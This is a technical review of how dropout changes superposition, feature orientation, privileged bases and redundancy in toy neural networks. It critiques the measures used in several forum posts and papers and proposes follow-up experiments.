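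Suppose that feature 1 matters and feature 2 has no importance at all. Their weights on the neuron are w and u, and λ is r/(1 − r) as before. With the best bias, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

(1 − w²)² + w²u² + λw² [ 3(w + u)² + w² + u² ]

The term w²u² is the ordinary interference that feature 2 causes in output 1. Everything after λ is the error that dropout adds, and the square brackets contain the neuron's mean squared activation. The 3(w + u)² part of this comes from the neuron's average value, which isn't zero because the features are spread between 0 and 1.

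If the features were centred on zero, the 3(w + u)² term would disappear. The best w² would then be 1/(1 + λ), so the ordinary interference would be smaller, as Pona argues. But dropout adds another λw²u², and the two terms sum to u², the same as without dropout. Giving feature 2 any weight would therefore not reduce the loss.

With the uncentred features, it does have a reason. Dropout does less damage to a neuron whose activation is close to zero, and a negative weight on feature 2 brings the average activation down. The best value is

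u = −3λw / (1 + 4λ)

which is −0.31w at a dropout rate of 0.15 and −0.55w at 0.4. A feature that is worth nothing to the loss ends up with more than half the weight of the important one. At r = 0.4 this counterweight reduces the loss by about 16% and lets the important feature's w² rise from 0.27 to 0.39.

This account also fits the conditions under which Pona saw the weak features. The square of an always-on feature's average is three times its variance. For a feature that is on in a tenth of inputs, the ratio is only 0.08, so the incentive nearly vanishes on sparse inputs. Elhage and colleagues note that when features are equally important and inputs are dense, the model stores arbitrary directions rather than individual features. Even without dropout, such a model gives partial weight to many features, and training with dropout can select directions whose averages cancel without increasing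 the loss.

If this explanation is right, "more superposition" overstates the effect. The minor features overlap with the major ones, but reconstructing them isn't the reason they remain. The explanation may also help account for the gradual transition, at least when importance varies. On dense inputs a minor feature already points partly away from an important one, so it could gradually grow into an antipodal partner as sparsity rises. Both ideas would take little compute to check. One test is to retrain the dense linear model with features spread between −1/2 and 1/2, where the weak features should disappear if the explanation is right.

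### Counting dimensions per feature

Besides the bar charts, Pona plotted dimensions per feature, m/||W||_F², against sparsity. The values were generally higher with dropout, which would mean each feature gets a larger share of the hidden dimensions.

A second forum post, *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, has similar curves. It grew out of a question in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023), a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, about whether dropout on the hidden layer ties features to particular neurons and whether the usual geometric arrangements survive it. Most of the post is about directions, but it also covers packing, with equally important features and several dropout rates. The plots of W^T W change visibly as dropout increases, though the post describes the change as hard to quantify.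 The number of dimensions per feature mostly rises with the dropout rate, and the post tentatively concludes that dropout inhibits superposition.

The two posts agree, then, but they rely on the same measure, and dropout distorts it. With rescaling, the squared length of a rare feature shrinks to 1 − r, both when it has a neuron to itself and when it belongs to an antipodal pair. The measure then rises even if the model stores exactly the same features in the same arrangement:

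| Dropout rate, with rescaling | One feature per neuron | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At a dropout rate of r = 0.5, a layer full of antipodal pairs has the same value as a clean layer with no superposition. Multiplying the curves by 1 − r wouldn't fully correct them, because the shrinkage also depends on sparsity. For a feature alone on its neuron with a trained bias, the value at r = 0.4 ranges from 1.67 when the feature is very rare to 3.67 when it is always on.

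Without rescaling, neither arrangement shrinks, and most of this distortion goes away. So it matters a good deal which version the experiments used, and neither post specifies it. Both show the dropout step without a rescaling factor, but the experiments may still have rescaled, because the standard dropout function in PyTorch, the library most such experiments use, does so automatically.

On fully dense inputs, the dropout model had fewer dimensions per feature than the clean one. This puzzled Pona and contradicts the bar charts. Pona suspected that partly stored features were distorting the measure, which is possible only if they added more squared weight than the main features had lost. For equally important dense features, the linear theory gives 1.67 dimensions per feature with rescaling at r = 0.4, and exactly 1 without it, the same as for a clean model. A value below the clean model's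 is unexpected either way, but much more so with rescaling. This is weak evidence that Pona's code didn't rescale, in which case the rise at higher sparsity would be mostly real.

The second post also has exceptions. At low dropout rates and certain sparsities, its dropout models have fewer dimensions per feature than the clean ones. The post suggests that dropout makes some of the "sticky" arrangements less attractive, but leaves the reason open. Longer weight vectors could produce the same dip without changing the number of features. If the code doesn't rescale the remaining activations after dropout, a feature spread over several otherwise unused neurons needs a longer weight vector to make up for the dropped neurons. With five neurons and a dropout rate of r = 0.1, the best squared length is 1.09, which would lower the measure from 1 to 0.92. The post does find that features avoid the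 neuron axes at low dropout rates, so some spreading is likely, but it is unclear whether there is enough to explain the dips.

The other evidence is more reliable. In the two-neuron plots, the absence of a fifth feature doesn't depend on scale. The bar charts separate two effects that dimensions per feature combines, since shrinkage shortens all the bars, while leaving features out removes some of them. In W^T W, uniform shrinkage multiplies every entry by the same number, so the picture fades but keeps its pattern. The colours on Pona's bars are less reliable. If they follow the overlap measure of Elhage and colleagues, they depend on the squared lengths of the other features. An antipodal pair that scores 1 in a clean model would then score 0.6 under rescaled dropout at r = 0.4, so its features would look less entangled than they are.

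D_i and the count that Guo and colleagues use would be better measures because uniform shrinkage doesn't affect them. Both can be computed from the same trained weights, but neither post reports them. Plotting either one against sparsity at each dropout rate would show how much of the rise in the existing curves comes from packing and how much from shorter weights.

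## How does dropout change the directions in which features are arranged?

In Pona's two-neuron models, dropout limits the number of features to four and fixes their directions. The features form two antipodal pairs, one along each neuron's axis. Elhage and colleagues rotated their noiseless two-neuron solutions into alignment before comparing them, because the angle carried no information. With dropout the angle matters, so a study of the geometry has to record both the shape the features form and its orientation relative to the neurons.

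### Losing a neuron from a pentagon

Suppose five features of length 1 point at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, with the first neuron as the horizontal axis and the second as the vertical one. If only the 144° feature is on, at full strength, the two neurons have values of −0.81 and 0.59. Dropout then removes the first neuron. The 144° feature has a weight of 0.59 on the surviving neuron, so its output is 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35. The 72° feature has a weight of 0.95 there, so its output is 0.56, which is higher even though that feature is off. Rescaling multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.

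The table gives the correct output and the largest false output for every case in which one neuron drops out, before rescaling.

| Active feature | First neuron removed: correct / largest false | Second neuron removed: correct / largest false |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.31 |
| 72° | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.31 |
| 144° | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 216° | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 288° | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.31 |

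The correct output is the largest in only three of the ten cases. With one neuron left, the hidden layer is a single number, and each output is that number times the feature's weight on the surviving neuron. The largest output belongs to the feature with the largest weight of the same sign as that number, whichever feature is on. The largest output can therefore be correct for at most two features per surviving neuron, one when the number is positive and one when it is negative. Rotating the pentagon could raise the total to at most four of the ten cases.

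Two antipodal pairs on the neuron axes fit this limit exactly. Four of their eight cases are fully correct and the other four return nothing, so the model sometimes loses a feature but never outputs one feature in place of another.

This supports Pona's intuition about why the pentagon disappears, but it doesn't explain why the pairs lie on the axes. Training minimises squared error, which doesn't penalise confusing two features more than losing one. If the same two pairs lie on the diagonals, removing a neuron always causes confusion, because it leaves the active feature tied with one of its perpendicular neighbours at half strength each. The average squared error on these inputs is still the same as for the aligned pairs. When only one feature is on, the pentagon has a slightly lower error than four features, despite the confusion it causes.

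A difference in how often features are on can overturn a slight advantage, though. Elhage and colleagues took a noiseless model with five equally important features and made one of them rarer. The pentagon stretched at first. Once the other features were on about 2.5 times as often as the rare one, it collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the model stopped storing the rare feature. Dropout shrinks the pentagon's advantage, so a smaller imbalance should cause the same collapse.

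Rotating the pentagon also barely changes its error under dropout. With zero biases and one active feature, the total error varies by less than 0.1%. If features in trained models tend to lie at particular angles, the cause must be other arrangements, nonzero biases, or inputs with several active features.

### Three regimes of orientation

*Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* plotted the direction of the longest feature vector in many two-neuron models at each dropout rate. Each feature was on with probability 0.2.

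Feature directions were spread evenly in the models trained without dropout. With dropout, they avoided the neuron axes at low rates and clustered on them at rates above about 50%. The alignment surprised the post's author, who had expected either little effect or a bias away from the axes. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The models trained at low dropout rates are a stronger example of this, since their neuron axes are special only because the features avoid them.

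Using the longest vector to measure a model's orientation can bias the result when the features are arranged irregularly, because dropout makes a feature's best length depend on its direction. At r = 0.4 with rescaling, the best squared length for a lone feature is 0.60 if it uses one neuron and 0.75 if it uses both equally. The longest vector would then tend to be the one nearest a diagonal, which could exaggerate the avoidance of the axes but couldn't produce the alignment at high rates. The choice of vector doesn't matter in a model with two antipodal pairs at right angles, since every feature makes the same angle with its nearest axis. Plotting all the stored features, instead of one per model, would show how large the bias is.

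The sample probably also includes models that training left in suboptimal arrangements, since Elhage and colleagues kept only the best of several runs and the post doesn't mention doing the same. Including such models is reasonable for studying what dropout training usually produces, but it makes the plots harder to compare with a calculation of the lowest loss.

The results also conflict on the dropout rate at which alignment begins. Pona used dropout rates no higher than 0.4, yet the features in the two-neuron plots were already on the axes. The other post finds alignment only above about 0.5. This may be because Pona's features differed in importance and the other post's did not, but nobody has varied importance and dropout rate together. The 0.5 threshold is therefore best treated as a result for one setup.

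### The kurtosis check

Pona replied to the post with a second kind of evidence, finding that higher dropout rates gave the hidden activations higher kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. Pona's finding is independent of the post's measurements, but Pona also wrote the other dropout study, so the evidence still comes from only two groups.

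*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests for a privileged basis by treating the values in one activation vector as samples from a distribution and measuring their kurtosis. If features point in random directions, each feature contributes roughly Gaussian values across the neurons. A sum of Gaussian values is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be 3. In a language model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the activations. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but there might still be one at 3 because the features' own activations might be Gaussian.

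The argument depends on having many neurons, but the toy models have few. For a vector in a random direction in m dimensions, the average kurtosis (measured around zero) is 3m/(m + 2), which gives 1.5 for two neurons, 2.1 for five and 2.8 for thirty. Kurtosis can range from 1, when all neurons are equally active, to m, when only one neuron is active, so a two-neuron layer can't reach 3 even with perfectly aligned features. The right baseline for a toy model is therefore a model of the same width trained without dropout, and Pona's comparison across dropout rates comes close to that.

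Pona doesn't specify in the comment whether dropout was on when the activations were recorded, or whether they were pooled over many inputs, and either would change what the kurtosis means. Dropout inserts zeros, which would raise the kurtosis even if the features' directions stayed the same. In a wide layer with Gaussian activations, dropout at rate r raises it from 3 to 3/(1 − r), or 6 at r = 0.5. Pooling activations over many sparse inputs would also produce heavy tails, because most inputs leave a given feature off.

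The check could also test low dropout rates. Features that avoid the axes spread their activity more evenly over the neurons, so as dropout increases, the kurtosis should first fall below the clean model's value and then rise. Pona reports only the rise. Measuring kurtosis at closely spaced dropout rates would show whether it falls first.

Other parts of training besides dropout can also single out the neurons. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed the effect in transformers to the Adam optimiser, after ruling out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reaches the same conclusion from small language models. In the two-neuron toy models, however, the features spread evenly without dropout, which is evidence against the optimiser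 as the main cause, provided that the post used the same optimiser throughout.

### Why features can avoid the axes

In a linear autoencoder with dropout, a single feature should lie on a diagonal. Mianjy and colleagues plot the loss for one feature and two neurons. The best weights form a circle without dropout, but with dropout they are only points on the diagonals, which move towards the origin as the dropout rate rises.

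Adding a second feature at right angles removes the preference in the linear model, but the output ReLU restores it. This example uses a dropout rate of 0.5 with rescaling, weights of length 1, zero biases and one active feature at full strength. When the features lie on the diagonals, the active one is (1, 1)/√2 and the other is (1, −1)/√2. Each combination of surviving neurons occurs a quarter of the time.

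| Surviving neurons | On the axes: active / other output | Squared error | On the diagonals: active / other output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 / 0 | 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 |
| First only | 2 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

The whole difference comes from the third row, where only the second neuron is left. The active feature's output is exactly right, and the ReLU changes the other feature's output from −1 to the correct value of 0.

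Weights of length 1 are too long for this dropout rate, since they return a value of 2 when both neurons are kept. With the best length for each arrangement, the errors fall to 0.50 on the axes and 0.43 on the diagonals, so the diagonals still have the lower error.

With four features in two antipodal pairs, the diagonals lose this advantage. The fourth feature, (−1, 1)/√2, receives the signal that the ReLU removed from its opposite, so the error in the third row rises from 0 to 1 and both arrangements have an average error of 1.00. Their average errors are equal at every dropout rate and every weight length on these inputs.

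The example therefore explains why models that store few features would avoid the axes. It doesn't by itself explain why features would move onto the axes at high dropout rates, because the diagonals are never worse than the axes.

### A possible cause of the switch

Inputs with several active features, and the biases, can each break the four-feature tie. They act in opposite directions.

When several features are active at once, dropout favours the diagonals. If two perpendicular features have values x and y, with x larger, and surviving aligned features come out at their correct values, the average squared error is lower on the diagonals by r(1 − r)·y(x − y). For x = 1 and y = 0.5, the difference is 0.25r(1 − r). Removing one neuron from the aligned arrangement loses one feature completely, whereas on the diagonals the surviving neuron keeps part of both signals or of their difference.

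A positive bias favours aligning features with the axes. If dropout removes a neuron from the aligned arrangement, the ReLUs of its two features receive only the bias. A small positive bias then supplies some of each feature's average value, which is the best available guess. In the diagonal arrangement, the remaining neuron still sends a signal to all four outputs and usually pushes two of them well below zero, where a small bias has no effect. Some of the lost features are among those two. The best bias grows with dropout, and for aligned features with a probability of 0.2 it rises from about 0.006 without dropout to about 0.06 at r = 0.5.

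The balance between these effects can be calculated for two antipodal pairs by assuming that all four features have the same length and the same bias, and optimizing both values separately for each arrangement.

| Dropout rate | Arrangement with the lower loss | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Diagonals | 1.2% |
| 22% | Equal | 0 |
| 50% | Axes | 2.5% |

So this simple account gives both regimes in the order the post observed, but it puts the switch at about 22%. Making the features rarer raises the switch point only slightly, to a limit of 26% as their probability goes to zero. A switch in this range is compatible with Pona's aligned pairs at r = 0.4, but incompatible with the other post's threshold of about 50% if that post's models held four features.

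The models may not all have stored the same number of features. With two stored features, the diagonals have a much larger advantage, and at a probability of 0.2 they keep the lower loss even at a dropout rate of 90%. A model that stores three features would presumably switch somewhere above 22%, if it switches at all. The orientation plots combine many trained models, so a mixture of feature counts could shift the apparent threshold. Near the switch, the losses also differ so little that gradient descent is unlikely to leave whichever arrangement it reaches first.

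A small experiment would test whether the biases cause the alignment. If they do, fixing them at zero should remove the alignment in models with two antipodal pairs, because the diagonals then have the lower loss at every dropout rate. Letting the biases train again should bring it back.

### Why the effect fades with dense features

When the experiment was repeated with dense features, the dependence on the neuron axes became much weaker or vanished. The post does not establish why, but the linear theory suggests a possible reason.

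The model stores dense, equally important features as arbitrary mixtures. In the two-neuron linear solution for these features, the two rows of W are at right angles and have equal lengths. Rotating the hidden layer preserves this, so the linear dropout penalty is the same at every angle. The ReLU makes some angles better than others when features are sparse, but it has less effect on dense features if most outputs stay positive.

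The longest feature vector is a useful marker of orientation when the features form a recognisable shape, but if the model stores mixtures of many features, it may just reflect which mixture training happened to reach. In that case we would expect an even spread of these vectors, so finding one doesn't show that dropout leaves dense representations unchanged.

### Nested dropout and wider layers

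Which neurons drop out together also affects the directions. In nested dropout, training picks a random position in the hidden layer and removes every neuron after it, so earlier neurons survive more often. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) proves that a linear autoencoder trained this way, with its weight vectors required to be orthonormal, has a unique best solution. In that solution, the neurons carry the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variation, in order of importance. Ordinary dropout usually leaves a linear autoencoder with many equally good solutions, so a result about alignment under one form of dropout may not hold under another.

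There is less evidence from toy models with more than two neurons. The privileged-basis post plots pairs of coordinates of the longest feature vector. For very sparse features, it again finds that features align with the neurons, and plots of W show the same alignment at dropout rates above roughly 50%. The post doesn't report whether features avoid the axes at low rates in these wider models.

No published study has mapped how dropout changes the triangles, tetrahedra and other shapes that wider models form without it. Pona concluded from the curves of dimensions per feature that dropout affects the geometry, but left the details to future work. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained other small networks with dropout and estimated the number of features, but did not map their arrangement. The question has attracted little work since Nanda posed it in *200 COP in MI Exploring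 Polysemanticity and Superposition*. An online tracker of Nanda's problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists one finished post for it.

Existing theory gives only a partial prediction. *Spectral Superposition* describes the features within each subspace as a tight frame, so their squared projections add up to the same total in every direction of that subspace. If a single tight frame fills the layer, this total is the same for every neuron however the features are rotated, so the linear dropout penalty doesn't favour any orientation.

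Layers that combine different shapes are less symmetrical. Consider five features in three neurons, with a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, all of length 1. If the pair lies on one neuron, that neuron has a total squared weight of 2, and the other two have 1.5 each. The linear penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares of these totals, which is 8.5. Rotating the whole shape until each neuron has a total of 5/3 lowers the sum to about 8.3, a reduction of only 2%. The linear theory predicts that dropout would tilt this shape away from the neuron axes, but the effect of the ReLU could easily outweigh such a small reduction, because the ReLU removes the pair's interference completely when the pair has a neuron to itself.

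Existing training methods would be enough to map the shapes. The fractions D_i would identify each shape, and the individual entries of W would show its orientation relative to the neurons. Comparing both across a range of dropout rates would show whether dropout breaks the larger shapes into antipodal pairs, as it does with the pentagon in two dimensions, or only rotates them.

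## Does noise make a network store the same feature more than once?

A feature's orientation affects how much of it survives when a neuron drops out. Engineers protect a message against lost symbols by sending more symbols than it needs. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that networks trained with noise learn to do something similar. If they are right, dropout should make networks more redundant, but how this would affect the number of features they hold is less clear.

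### Spreading and copying

Storing a feature "more than once" can mean spreading it over several neurons that each carry part of the signal. It can also mean keeping several copies that are each sufficient on their own, so the network can still use one if another disappears.

Within a single hidden layer, storing a feature along two directions produces the same values as storing it once along their sum. If the encoder writes a feature's value x along directions u and v, the layer contains xu + xv, which equals x(u + v). Whether the two parts act as backups for each other depends on how the next layer reads them.

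The ReLU-output model can't use copies of a feature as backups, because its tied weights give each feature a single vector W_i for both encoding and decoding. Output i sums the contributions from the neurons that W_i uses, so the sum shrinks when some of them drop out. A strong feature damaged by dropout can therefore produce the same output as a weak one.

Suppose a full-strength feature has five neurons to itself at a dropout rate of r = 0.4. With the best weight length, the toy model's average squared error is 0.12. A decoder that picked any surviving neuron and scaled up its value would recover the feature exactly unless all five neurons dropped out, which happens 1% of the time, so its average squared error would be 0.01.

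So the toy model allows spreading but not copying. For each feature, the quantity

(Σ_k W_ki²)² / Σ_k W_ki⁴

measures the spread. It is 1 for a feature on one neuron and q for a feature spread evenly over q neurons. Neither forum post on dropout reports it, but the shift onto the neuron axes at high dropout rates means that features go from using two neurons to using one. Strong dropout therefore reduces spreading in these two-neuron models.

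A network can also spread a feature across several neurons for reasons unrelated to noise. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network trained on eight logical clauses with 16 neurons in its first layer. The network had enough neurons to give each clause its own, but training produced overlapping groups of neurons instead. According to the paper, gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping code and then can't move away from it. Spread-out features in a network trained with dropout are therefore weak evidence that dropout caused the spreading, unless a network of the same size trained without noise has fewer of them.

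### The coding argument

Marshall and Kirchner treat a network layer as a communication channel with capacity C, the most information it can carry. Dropout at rate r erases a fraction r of the neurons' values. If the network's code has no redundancy, each dropout layer removes a fraction r of the remaining capacity, leaving about C(1 − r)^N after N such layers. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy for later layers to rebuild the missing values, so the capacity stays near C(1 − r) at any depth.

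| Dropout layers, at r = 0.2 | Without error correction | With error correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80C | 0.80C |
| 2 | 0.64C | 0.80C |
| 5 | 0.33C | 0.80C |
| 10 | 0.11C | 0.80C |

The formulas agree when there is only one dropout layer, as in the toy model. Redundancy then makes the surviving information more reliable without increasing its average amount. If ten neurons carry ten unrelated values at r = 0.2, eight values survive on average, and which ones survive varies from step to step. A good code would carry fewer values, but all of them would survive on most steps.

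Marshall and Kirchner prove the single-layer result by comparing dropout with an erasure channel, a standard model in which each symbol either arrives intact or is visibly missing. The match is imperfect because a dropped neuron looks the same as a neuron whose value is zero. The network can avoid this ambiguity by never using zero. For a neuron that can take 256 values, giving up zero reduces its capacity by less than 0.1%.

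A deeper network would have to repair the damage from noise at each layer, because adding redundancy only at the input is not enough. Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi, in *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*, study a chain of erasure channels with a relay between each pair. If the relays only forward what they receive, even the best code at the source can't exceed the capacity of the whole chain, which is 0.33C in the five-layer example. If every relay decodes the message and encodes it again, the chain can carry as much as its worst single link. Hidden layers can in principle compute such repairs, but the toy model has no further layer to do this.

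Reaching C(1 − r) also takes many neurons, since the number that survive varies from step to step. If ten neurons encode eight values at r = 0.2, at least eight neurons must survive, and on 32% of steps fewer do. A code for five values fails on only 0.6% of steps, but it uses half of the layer's capacity instead of 80%.

*Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks* (2020) proves a related limit for codes that work on batches of fixed size. Applied to layers of m neurons, it limits the capacity after N layers to at most C(1 − r^m)^N, because nothing gets through if all the neurons in any one layer drop out. With two neurons per layer, r = 0.5 and five layers, the bound is 0.24C, less than half of C(1 − r). With ten neurons per layer, it is 0.995C, so this bound barely restricts capacity.

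Marshall and Kirchner calculate that an optimal code for the noiseless toy model needs about 1 − S dimensions per feature when the values have high precision. They find that this fits Elhage and colleagues' results well except at the "sticky" values. If dropout reduces the capacity to a fraction 1 − r, the same reasoning gives (1 − S)/(1 − r) dimensions per feature, an increase of two thirds at r = 0.4. The existing curves can't be used to test this prediction, because the shrinkage from rescaled dropout raises the measured dimensions per feature by the same factor for rare features.

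### Evidence from a deep autoencoder

To check that a network can learn error correction, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep autoencoder to preserve information under dropout. They then estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer, which measures how much knowing the layer reduces uncertainty about the input. This information decays with depth in a random network, but they found no exponential decay in the trained one. They present this as evidence that networks can learn an error-correcting scheme in some settings.

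Estimates of mutual information need care. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that if the input is continuous and dropout switches neurons fully on or off, the true mutual information is infinite, or zero if dropout almost always cuts off the signal completely. It can be infinite because every neuron survives with some probability, and an undamaged real number can carry unlimited information. They call any finite estimate in this setting "infinitely wrong".

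Marshall and Kirchner's capacity formulas avoid the problem by giving each neuron finite precision, but their test uses an estimator of continuous mutual information, so its absolute values mean little if the inputs were continuous. The comparison between the two networks is still informative, because the estimator detected much more information about the input in the deep layers of the trained one. Adilova and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the mutual information becomes finite when the activations are multiplied by continuous random factors. Repeating the test with such noise would make its results more reliable.

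From the theory and this test, Marshall and Kirchner conclude that moderate noise makes a network's code more redundant and discourages neurons that represent only one feature. They also found signs of redundancy in an image model trained with more dropout. Their conclusion is about polysemanticity and doesn't imply that superposition increases. In their illustration, dropout loses information both when each feature has its own neuron and when the code uses superposition, while a polysemantic code with overlapping neurons can recover.

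### Tests for copies

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, considered copies in the stricter sense. They reasoned that a network with enough capacity can withstand dropout by copying information from one direction to several others. Training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. At a dropout rate of r = 0.2, two copies on separate neurons are both dropped 4% of the time, and all three of three copies 0.8% of the time, so further copies soon bring little benefit.

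They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, trained at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks had learned the true labels and others had memorised random ones. After training, they removed neurons in random order and recorded the accuracy on the training set. Both kinds of network lost little accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks with random labels lost accuracy much faster, as predicted.

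The networks with true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. If dropout determined the number of copies, robustness should have increased with the rate. Digits can be recognised from many overlapping clues, so these networks may already have had more redundancy than they needed to withstand dropout. Removing neurons shows how much damage a network can tolerate, but not whether copies of features are the reason.

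Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) measured redundancy more directly in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several neurons carry about a target into parts. These parts include redundant information, which is available from each neuron separately, and synergistic information, which is available only from the neurons together, as when the target is the XOR of two bits (1 when the bits differ).

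Their networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons and learned either to copy the first of two input bits or to compute the XOR of both. They trained 20 networks per condition, with dropout rates up to 0.5, and found that dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. In the copying task, it also removed information about the second bit, which the network didn't need.

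Networks trained with dropout also became harder to damage. Those that copied a bit could lose more than half of their neurons before performance suffered, but the XOR networks remained very sensitive to the loss of their most synergistic neurons.

These results support Marshall and Kirchner's argument, but the measurement can report redundancy where nothing is duplicated. There is no agreed definition of redundancy, so Proca and colleagues checked two, and both have this problem. If one neuron carries bit A, another carries an unrelated bit B, and the target is the pair (A, B), each neuron has one bit of information about the target. Both definitions then report one bit of redundancy. Proca and colleagues used the whole next layer as the target, so this could affect their numbers. Using one feature at a time as the target would avoid the problem, because the neuron carrying B has no information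 about A.

### Counting effective features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues asked what dropout does to the number of features in networks where nobody knows the features in advance. They begin by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a layer's activations into many components, of which only a few are active at a time. Each component i then receives a share p_i of the total activation across all inputs, and the number of effective features is

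F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If four components each have a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, even though all four are still in use. So F can fall either because a network drops features or because it relies more heavily on a few of them. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and call it superposition when the result is above 1.

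The measure was validated on 100 noiseless toy models with 20 features, five neurons and a wide range of sparsities. Its values from the SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with values taken directly from the toy models' weights. This is strong evidence that the measure follows changes in packing caused by sparsity, but it doesn't establish that the measure works equally well when dropout causes the change.

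The result also depends on the quality of the SAE. An SAE can split one feature into several components, which inflates the count, or merge several into one, which lowers it. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the SAE, if the penalty on its activations was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 the count kept growing, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading F as a literal number of features.

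Identical settings may still affect two networks differently, because their activations can differ in size while the penalty stays fixed. Mianjy and colleagues show that in a linear network with separate encoder and decoder weights, the dropout objective stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. This also holds for a hidden ReLU layer. Training can therefore settle on larger or smaller activations without changing what the network computes.

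The penalty would cause an SAE to discard more components from a layer with smaller activations. For example, if a component has the same activation whenever it is on, an SAE with tied weights, no bias and a penalty of 0.1 minimizes its loss by keeping the component at an activation of 0.15 and discarding it at 0.075. Scaling all layers to the same average activation before training the SAEs would remove this possible source of error.

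### The sparse-parity experiment

The dropout experiment used small networks trained on three parity tasks. Each input has 12 data bits, four per task, and three bits that select the active task. The network must decide whether the active task's four bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Bereska and colleagues varied the width of the network's single hidden layer from 16 to 128 neurons and the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and trained three SAEs on each network.

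The measured number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%, although one might expect the measure to show more superposition if each feature occupies more neurons under dropout. The decline was steeper in narrow networks than in wide ones. Accuracy also fell.

The measure wouldn't normally count redundant copies of a feature as extra features. A feature stored on two neurons that always fire together is a single direction, and an SAE can represent it with one component. This holds if researchers record the activations with dropout off, as they usually do when evaluating a network. With dropout on, one neuron would sometimes fire without the other, and the SAE might need two components for the same feature.

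Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout increases polysemanticity while reducing superposition. Each feature occupies more neurons so that it can survive dropout, which makes the neurons more polysemantic. This redundancy uses up capacity, so the network stops representing its less essential features. They see the greater sensitivity of narrow networks as support, since those networks have less spare capacity.

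A layer can store fewer features while each neuron responds to more of them. Suppose a layer of eight neurons stores eight features, one per neuron. With dropout, it might store only four features, each along a generic direction spread over all eight neurons. Each neuron would then respond to four features instead of one, while the ratio of stored features to neurons would fall from 1 to 0.5. A suitable decoder could recover all four features after the loss of any four neurons.

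But spreading features across neurons doesn't use up capacity by itself. Eight features can each be spread evenly over all eight neurons and still be at right angles to one another. Each then has a full dimension under the measure of Scherlis and colleagues. Bereska and colleagues cite their account of features competing for limited capacity in support. Capacity is lost when the features must be recoverable after neurons drop out. If one neuron drops out, seven numbers remain, and they can't determine eight independent values. A layer that must withstand the loss of any four of its eight neurons can hold at most four independent features.

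In the linear theory, dropout both spreads features across neurons and removes the weaker ones. If a tied linear autoencoder with five neurons has to reproduce features at strengths of 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24, Mianjy and colleagues' solution predicts that it keeps all five features at a dropout rate of 0.4, four at 0.5 and two at 0.8. The neurons carry equal shares, so the two remaining features are spread over all five neurons. This fits the proposal that less essential features disappear first, although linear networks don't use superposition.

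### A rival explanation

Bereska and colleagues inferred the redundancy in the parity networks from the falling feature count rather than measuring it, and they describe the finding as preliminary. Accuracy also fell, which suggests a simpler explanation for the lower count. Dropout may have stopped the networks from learning the tasks properly, leaving them with fewer features to store.

Parity makes this explanation plausible because changing any one of the four bits changes the answer, so the network has to combine all of them, as in XOR. Proca and colleagues' XOR networks stayed fragile even after training with dropout, so learning redundancy may be especially hard on such tasks.

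The effect of width also fits this explanation. At a dropout rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 neurons keeps 1.6 of them on average, and on 19% of training steps it keeps none. A layer of 128 neurons keeps about 13 on average. We would expect the narrow network to learn less, and so to lose more features, whether or not it stores anything redundantly.

The experiment also lacks the equal-performance control that Pona used for the toy models. Comparing the dropout network with a clean network stopped at the same accuracy would show how much of the fall in effective features comes from poor performance. It would also help to test settings in which dropout hasn't yet reduced accuracy, because if the feature count already falls there, poor learning can't be the main reason.

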